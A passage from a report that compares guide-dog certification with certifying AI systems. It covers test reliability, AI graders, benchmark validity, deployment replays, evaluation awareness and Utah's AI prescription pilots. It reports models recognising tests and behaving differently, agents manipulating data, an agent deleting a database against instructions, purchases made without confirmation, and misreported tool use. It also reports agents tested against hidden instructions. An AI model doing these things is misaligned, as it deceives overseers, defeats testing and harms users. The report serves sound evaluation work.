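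Some people also have a reason to make an AI system fail. Political campaigns now write web pages hoping that chatbots will repeat them. Hardly anyone tries to trick guide dogs, and a person who found a way to distract one would gain no power over the others. An attacker who finds a phrase that defeats one copy of an AI system can use it on every identical copy, and may be able to practise in private first. A certificate based on ordinary use could therefore become misleading once somebody tries to get round the safeguards.

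### One fault in many copies

Wood worries most about networked weapons, in which a single mistake could spread to many machines. The same can happen with ordinary products. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that one group of safeguards was inactive for 11 months of exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models, or roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. This volume is not evidence of misuse, but it shows how often one configuration fault can repeat before somebody corrects it.

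Suppose that each qualified guide dog has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that its examination missed, and that the flaws are unrelated. Among 1,000 dogs, about ten will have a flaw. If an AI system has the same chance of a hidden flaw and 1,000 customers use identical copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number with a flaw is ten in both cases, but only the AI system could fail all 1,000 customers at once.

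An assessor should demand stronger evidence as the number of copies of an AI system grows, because a mistake in the assessment will affect more people. That evidence has to come from more varied tests rather than from testing more copies. An assessor who tests a hundred dogs learns something about how dogs vary, but testing a hundred identical copies is no more informative than testing one copy a hundred times.

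A fault that all copies share is also easier to correct once someone discovers it. A supplier that learns of one faulty copy knows that the rest have the same fault and can often correct them all on the same day, while a charity that learns of one frightened dog still has to examine the others separately. Customers would benefit from these faster corrections only if they reported failures to one place and the supplier could reach every copy.

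### When copies can share a certificate

Two copies of an AI system can reasonably share a certificate if all their parts match and they do the same job in the same context. The assessor then only has to confirm that they match, as an inspector does with aircraft of one design. This is easier for software, since a computer can check whether two sets of files are identical. But a computer can't confirm that a supplier is running the same model on a distant server, so the supplier would have to declare that to the assessor and report any change.

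Testing one copy of an AI system is not enough to certify another copy that uses different local data, even if the software is the same. For example, two hospitals might install the same assistant for checking prescriptions. One records every dose in milligrams, and the other has old records that mix milligrams with micrograms. The assistant could be safe in the first hospital and make thousandfold errors in the second. The second hospital would need its own test, at least of the tasks that involve those records.

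Copies of an AI system with lasting memory diverge even if they start with the same data. Each installation of Springdrift receives a permanent identity when it first runs and then builds up its own store of facts, past cases and email. Two installations would be almost the same on the first day, like puppies from one litter, but after several months of work for different owners they would have learned different things. A certificate issued on the first day would not show how either one behaved by then.

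Some copies of an AI system share a live memory, so whatever one learns becomes available to the others. Certifying these copies separately would make little sense, because something bad that one learns from a customer could change how they all behave. The assessor should treat the group as one system and test whether information from one user can affect another.

In less obvious cases, an assessor can measure whether the copies have become different enough to matter. Suppose one copy does the same 200 tasks 20 times, starting from the same saved state, and makes four to ten errors each time. If copies from 15 workplaces also make four to ten errors, there is little sign that their memories have changed how well they do the job. A copy that makes 25 errors needs separate attention. The tasks must draw on each copy's memory and local records, or the test will miss the differences between copies.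 Even then, similar error totals could hide a rare and dangerous failure in one copy.

An operator could keep the copies alike by clearing their memories after every job. A chatbot that gives out voting deadlines would lose little from this, but clearing them would defeat the purpose of an agent like Springdrift, which is meant to become more useful as it learns about its owner's affairs. An agent that keeps its memories will need to be certified more like a guide dog, with a test of the particular system and continued checks on what it has learned since.

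## Whether AI behaviour tests repeat and predict

Before relying on a test of an AI system, an assessor needs to know whether its scores repeat and whether they predict anything, the same questions researchers had about dog tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies psychologists' terms for reliability to language models. Running the same prompt again under the same settings measures test-retest reliability, while asking the same question in different words measures parallel-forms reliability. Retesting is necessary because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Even with this randomness turned down to zero, rounding differences in the computation can change an answer, and the supplier may have replaced the model without announcing it.

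### Identical runs

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each. They did so through both the developer interface (the API), which most testers use, and the public chat products. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent in the chat products.

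This is raw agreement, so it isn't comparable with the correlations of about 0.4 in the dog studies. Agreement was also easier to reach because many of the questions were easy for the models. If a system got a random 90 per cent of questions right on each run, its results would match between two runs on 82 per cent of questions. Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, GPT-5.4 Thinking's agreement with itself was 18 percentage points lower in ChatGPT than through the developer interface.

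Results on long tasks are harder to repeat. *GardenBench* (2026) cites work by Mehta in which the success rate of agents (systems that act through tools over many steps) could fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when they had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had the same 60 per cent chance of success, agents would succeed on all eight runs for fewer than 2 per cent of tasks. The agents must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a certifier can't tell which tasks are which from one run.

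Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a score for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, since users can plan around either. A task completed half the time scores 0, and one completed four times in five scores only 0.36. They combined this score with measures of how well agents coped with rewording and broken tools, and how well their stated confidence matched their success. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, accuracy had improved over two years, but reliability had improved only slightly.

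### New wordings and later dates

Newer models answer simple questions much more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15, asked each version 50 times, and worked out the amount at which the model switched from the coin toss to the fixed amount. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, including 68 variations in the text.

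| | Spread between identical runs (tokens) | Shift when the options swap places (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 |

The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these numbers measure variation, so it was the least stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steadier models calculate which option pays more on average. A calculation gives the same answer whatever the wording, so their steadiness may be weak evidence of a general attitude to risk. When the researchers raised the stakes from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 per cent of the expected payoff for certainty. A fund manager who tested it only with small sums would have misjudged how it handled large ones, even though its answers were almost perfectly repeatable.

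Irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, can still change results a great deal. In one scenario, an AI system has to choose how much freedom from human review to accept, and its options include a gamble and a safe choice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and on 1 per cent when the safe choice came first. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter but no reason. An assessor who tested only one order would have concluded that the system usually refuses or that it almost never does.

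The effect of item order can also look like change over time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the scores chatbots gave jumped from one day to the next, although a day's news could hardly have affected their judgement of actions taken months earlier. The most likely cause was that the items came in a different order each day. Over 25 days, the scores of most models drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which they differed from other models on a single day. The differences between models therefore remained recognisable for nearly a month, even though their scores changed.

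Some changes over time are real. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks for changes in 189 commercial model services over more than four months. The method compares the probabilities a model gives to a single next word, and a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. It detected about two changes per service per year on one hosting company's services. The method can't show whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous, but a certifier could use it as a signal to test again.

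### Asking a model about itself

Dog questionnaires rely on people who have watched the dog, but researchers give personality questionnaires to the language model itself, and its answers are a poor guide to its behaviour.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) covers tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Most models were little affected by a change in the punctuation at the end of a question, but reversing the answer options made a large difference. On the sexism test, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent answers only 19 per cent of the time. A larger model would probably do better, but an answer that depends on the order of the options can't be evidence of an attitude.

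Even when a model answers a questionnaire consistently, its answers may not match its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) collected 27 answers to each questionnaire item from each of 12 open models, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness, and found that the personalities the models described differed from how they behaved. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made the comparison fairer by building scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements. Across 25 models, the answers often failed to predict even which models would show more of a trait than others. Some of the mismatch may be good judgement. For example, a model may report that it usually recommends putting the other person's view first, but advise against doing so when that view is harmful.

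The questionnaires might also fail because they describe human personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with traits drawn from how language models behave. It compared the models' answers with the ratings that 151 people and three AI graders gave to 2,500 samples of the models' writing. Answers and behaviour matched on only one of the five traits, verbosity. AI graders could also agree with a model's description of itself when people did not, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI graders might wrongly conclude that it worked.

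*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When models answered a detailed questionnaire in the same session as the behaviour test, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. When the questionnaire and the test took place in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted behaviour on a test of honesty. A certificate has to hold for later sessions, so a questionnaire about sycophancy would be useless for certification.

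### Who marks the answers

A behaviour test may produce tens of thousands of replies, and researchers usually have another AI model mark them. On the chance-corrected scale used for the dog tests, researchers commonly treat agreement of 0.67 as acceptable and 0.8 as good.

With clear rules, AI graders can do as well as people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct, two AI graders had an agreement score of 0.94 on 20,548 replies. Three people who marked 1,000 of those replies had a score of 0.88. Agreement was lowest when the request for misconduct was covert. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, the score was 0.71 between an AI grader and people, and 0.76 among people.

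Matters of clinical judgement are harder to grade. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI graders on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The graders' individual agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and their majority vote reached 0.74, no better than the best single grader. Agreement was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. Reporting only the overall 0.74 would hide that the graders could hardly measure one of the dangers. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, agreement among three AI graders was also low on one measure, at 0.42.

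An AI grader can also give different verdicts on the same material. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models mark the same material three times. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, their consistency across runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When they chose the better of two conversations, it fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61 per cent of cases. Switching off the randomness made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points, so it is a better remedy than switching off the randomness.

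Newer graders seem more consistent. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models repeated each judgement five times and matched their usual verdict between 83 and 96 per cent of the time, though each model judged at most about two dozen items. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that a consistent grader can still be unreliable, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

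Kaplan points out that a constant bias does little harm when an assessor monitors a system by comparing it before and after a change, because the bias affects both scores. But when a certificate has a fixed pass mark, a lenient grader will pass systems that should fail.

Automatic checks without an AI grader make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 failures on five benchmarks and found that 15 per cent had been scored wrongly. In one case the agent had correctly listed the five posts it was asked for, and in another it was asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. Undeserved passes would worry a certifier more, but the audit covered only failures, so it didn't measure them.

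### Benchmarks and real use

The names of many benchmarks are a poor guide to what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, such as how it defined what it measured. Only about half discussed whether the benchmark was valid. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same review found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27 per cent chose at least some of their items for convenience. This standard is lower than that of the better dog studies, which at least counted how many dogs later qualified.

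A model's scores can depend on how users reach it. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat products than through the developer interface. On a sycophancy test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in its chat product. Across the benchmarks, the two routes' rankings of the seven systems correlated at only 0.52. Adding the chat products' published instructions to the developer interface made its consistency similar to theirs but did not close the accuracy gap.

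Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so a difference between models may explain part of the gap. As with the voting questions, a certifier can avoid the problem by testing the product itself.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores agents both on cases they could see while working and on hidden cases. The three strongest models tested this way scored 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero. But on five of nine tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. A test can therefore predict well if its cases are a fair sample of the work to come, which is a strong reason to draw them from the customer's own work.

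Reports from real deployments support the same conclusion, though less rigorously. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analyses 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software, and describes a recurring pattern in which systems did well on benchmarks but were disappointing in use. For example, systems that helped students finish tasks often failed to improve what the students later remembered. Rabanser and colleagues list more dramatic cases. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such cases prove that systems can fail after doing well in tests, but they can't be used to calculate how often this happens.

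### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has run the most direct check on whether safety tests predict conduct in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the same graders measured the rates in actual use. Testing a model on real conversations is more like an instructor walking blindfolded with a guide dog on real pavements than like testing the dog in a yard.

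The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real results. Across the GPT-5 series, there were 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven, about the same as chance.

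Predicting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any forecast will correlate well if it reflects that some problems are far more common than others in every model. A stricter test compares the replays with the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate overall. Rates had changed substantially in 11 categories, the ones an assessor most needs to know about, and the replays were more accurate in eight of those.

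The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the set-up had matched the product exactly.

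All of this evidence comes from OpenAI staff using private data, but outsiders can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This method still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A hospital or bank could probably do better by replaying its own recorded enquiries, though nobody in this study tried it.

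Replays are hardest for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original records and a matching copy of the code, an AI judge could hardly tell simulated work from real work.

### When a model recognises a test

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI tests, and many tests look nothing like ordinary use. A model can therefore sometimes recognise a test, and may behave differently because of it.

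*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on area under the curve, the measure used for the dog questionnaires. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so models released since then can probably do better. The results also depend on the examples, because models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whichever model was judging.

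Williams and colleagues compared how well GPT-5.2 recognised several kinds of material. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript. Another monitor checked the original model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

| | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
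| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

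A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. When asked directly whether it is being tested, it may notice clues it would otherwise ignore. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all had internal activity that distinguished tests from real use, but such activity need not affect a reply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but when researchers inserted or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open models, the answers changed little or not at all. The paper also cites evidence that knowledge of tests can make a model behave more safely even when it doesn't mention them, so reading its reasoning isn't a sufficient check.

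Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, and a certifier should be willing to do the same.

An invented worst case shows how much misbehaviour a passed test could miss. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 in 100 of the conversations it classifies as real, and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99 per cent of test items correctly, an assessor who runs 10,000 of them should expect to see one case of misbehaviour. In 10,000 real conversations, 5.4 per cent of which it misclassifies as tests, there would be about 95 cases. More tests of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident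 in the wrong answer. Replayed conversations would reveal nearly the true rate, since the system would rarely classify them as tests.

Stress in a test room also distorts a dog's behaviour, although the dog doesn't know it is being assessed. Fear can make strays growl in a kennel, and stress can make a dangerous dog freeze and look calm. A tester can often reduce the stress by giving the dog time to settle. When an AI system recognises a test, an undeserved pass is the more likely result, because the test rewards good behaviour, although Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation is real. More time in the test won't help with this, so the assessor has to make the test look like the job.

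### From one setting to another

Good conduct in one task is weak evidence of good conduct in a similar one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two scenarios in which an assistant checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and then writes a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in 4.5 per cent when it was for the renewal of a government research grant. Two scenarios can't show which detail caused the difference, but an assessor who had tested only the grant task would have greatly underestimated misconduct in the journal task.

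Mikaelson and colleagues compared risk-taking across 21 contexts and found that the effect of context depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated nearly every scenario like a bare gamble with the same numbers, except for a teachers' pension fund, where they were more cautious. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its baseline in nine of 13 realistic scenarios. That makes its behaviour harder to predict from a simple test, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since many teachers would want the person managing their pensions to be more careful than someone playing for tokens.

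Studies of fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow subject, show that the resulting bad conduct can spread to other subjects or stay mostly within the one trained. Kaplan describes work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to assert that AI should enslave humanity. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), harmful behaviour increased mainly in the subject of the training, such as privacy, and broad safety tests showed no considerable rise. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as teaching material behaved well on the standard questions, but gave harmful answers to some of them when the researchers framed the questions in classroom language like that of the training. GPT-4o did not show this effect, but a general safety test could miss it in a model that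 does.

A system's behaviour can also change when it moves from conversation to action. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training in chat form to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its chat answers then looked safe, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Similarly, a horse that is calm on a lead rope may not be calm under a rider. In both cases, the remedy is to test the animal or system doing the work.

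Even a single setting can determine whether a test detects a problem. Kaplan trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, its answers to safety questions hardly changed until the harmful share of the advice reached 90 per cent. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as that share rose. Operators often reduce reasoning to save money, so a certificate based on tests with reasoning on should not cover the system with reasoning off.

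### Where AI testing already does better

Harvey and colleagues could retest each guide dog puppy only once, when it was older and had already encountered the toy robin. Mikaelson and colleagues made 17,750 calls to Claude Opus 5 in one part of their study, with no memory carried over between calls. They could change the order of two options and nothing else, so they could isolate the cause of any consistent difference more clearly than dog researchers usually can.

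AI testers can also check the test itself. Kaplan compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. Kaplan then gave the model measured amounts of harmful training to find out how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. With a modest number of questions, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, and most of the remaining noise came from variation in the model rather than from the AI grader. A puppy temperament test can't ethically be checked this way, because testers would have to make puppies more fearful by set amounts.

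A large number of trials can still give false confidence if many of them repeat the same situations. Kaplan asked 180 questions about self-interest, but these were six wordings each of 30 situations, so they count statistically as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Asking a system one question 1,000 times shows very precisely how it responds to that question, but almost nothing about how it will respond to a different one. An assessor who can run 3,000 trials will usually learn more about how a system will do a job by testing 300 situations ten times each than by testing ten situations 300 times each.

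## Schemes that approve an AI system for a stated use

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew patients' prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the permission is temporary and covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. Utah officials stress that they are not endorsing the product, but the arrangement is still more like qualifying an individual guide dog than approving a breed.

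### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions. The company and state officials signed the agreement in October 2025. The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, including treatments for asthma, high blood pressure and depression. It may not renew controlled substances, start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

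A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it authorises the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

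Under the original terms, doctors would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then check 5 to 10 per cent of all renewals each month. In these checks, doctors judge the AI's work on actual renewals. Doctronic's application relied on weaker evidence, a study in which its AI and human clinicians chose matching treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is a different job from renewing a prescription.

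Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

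The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the system, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second look at the others might have raised new objections. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

The system also seems to have been cautious. Reviewers thought the caution was unnecessary in 31 per cent of the clinical cases it declined to renew and passed on. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would question, and the results from the first five months can't show how many more.

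### What counts as a pass

Doctronic's original agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah did set them for its next pilot, in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agreement rate must be more than 98 per cent on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

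Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall far short of Legion's standard, and its 97 per cent would also fall short. But a human doctor might too. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with one another. If two doctors differ on one renewal in ten, no system can agree with both 98 per cent of the time. A regulator that sets such a standard has to say whether one doctor's objection counts as a disagreement or whether a second doctor can overrule it.

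An agreement rate also counts a needless question about a patient's last blood test the same as a dangerous drug combination. Doctronic therefore sorted its disagreements by medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months after launch, the cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

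The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then. This is weak evidence about how the system would perform without a doctor's review, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal and could stop a dangerous one. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but this is less reassuring about people who try to obtain a drug by deception. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was benefiting patients.

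Utah has since approved AI systems for other jobs. The table compares the supervision of the two renewal pilots with that of Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | Prescribing acne creams and gels to adults |
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients (since changed) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
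| Doctor reviews soon after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Required agreement | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla's pilot began in September 2026 and ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from treatments that people have approved in advance. It must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, and under the state's rules for this kind of pilot it must not miss any such case in the first stage. This rule is probably more useful than the 95 per cent requirement. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations,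 but a wrong choice between two mild creams matters much less than treating a pregnant woman with an unsuitable drug.

### Changing and ending the permission

Utah originally let Doctronic's system move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs, and the office's approval, before that group advances. The old rule would have allowed a system tested mostly on blood pressure tablets to start renewing antidepressants without prior review. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if the state uses those as its groups, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances.

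The office also removed two drugs, the sedative butalbital and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Both changes narrow the permission to what the evidence covers. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 per cent of cases in the next stage, but the signed agreement requires doctors to check every decision for 1,000 patients.

The agreement covers changes to the AI itself in much less detail. It doesn't specify a model version or which updates would send the system back to the first stage. Yet Doctronic plans to update the system regularly and to use clinical outcomes in further training. The state could demand a new review after an update, since it may end the agreement at any time for any reason. But by then, Doctronic's doctors might have spent months reviewing a version that patients no longer use.

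Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the state will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who merely lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the named doctor has less reason to watch the system closely than a dog handler has to watch a dog, since a handler who ignores the dog's behaviour can lose a licence.

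The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) did not suspend it, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The two have since set up a joint working group. The office also plans to approve outside evaluators to examine new proposals.

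Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Extending it requires a new decision by the office, and it is unclear whether the office has made one. As of August, the system was still in the first stage, so there were no results from renewals it issued without prior review.

### A private certificate for AI agents

A company that sells AI agents can now buy a certificate for one of them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The society controls cover misuse that could harm the public, such as help with cyberattacks.

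Organisations can be certified under ISO 42001, an established standard, for how they manage their AI. AIUC-1 applies instead to a particular agent as a customer would use it. The difference is like that between accrediting a guide dog school and qualifying one of its dogs.

Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor and the assessors first decide which agent to examine. AIUC staff then look for gaps in its safeguards and help the vendor fix them. Next they try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or obey instructions hidden in a document. Finally, an auditor checks the evidence and reports to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

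Schellman describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. The tests also depend on what the agent can do. For example, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, says a voice agent is tested for risks specific to voice. This is better than giving every agent the same checklist, but two voice agents can have very different jobs. One that books restaurant tables and one that takes insurance claims could withstand the same attacks, and a buyer would still need to know whether the second can handle insurance claims.

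An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes a similar three-monthly requirement for tests of harmful answers and of answers outside the agent's job. These tests are more frequent than the yearly test of an explosives dog, but a supplier can still change a model the day after a test, and customers might then use an untested version for almost three months.

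Zeltser's main concern is that the vendor controls much of the process. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. A vendor could have a simple version certified and sell a version with more permissions. The vendor also picks and pays the auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Some controls on safety and harm to society also need a closer look, because a vendor may be able to satisfy them with documents alone.

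AIUC has an even larger stake, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The guide dog rules discourage a similar overlap between training and certifying.

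AIUC's founders reply that an insurer has good reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent causes harm. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tests, reports that AIUC earns commission on another insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. This weakens the founders' argument. If that insurer kept losing money, it would presumably end the partnership or raise its prices, which puts some pressure on AIUC, but the pressure would take time to reach the people who run the tests.

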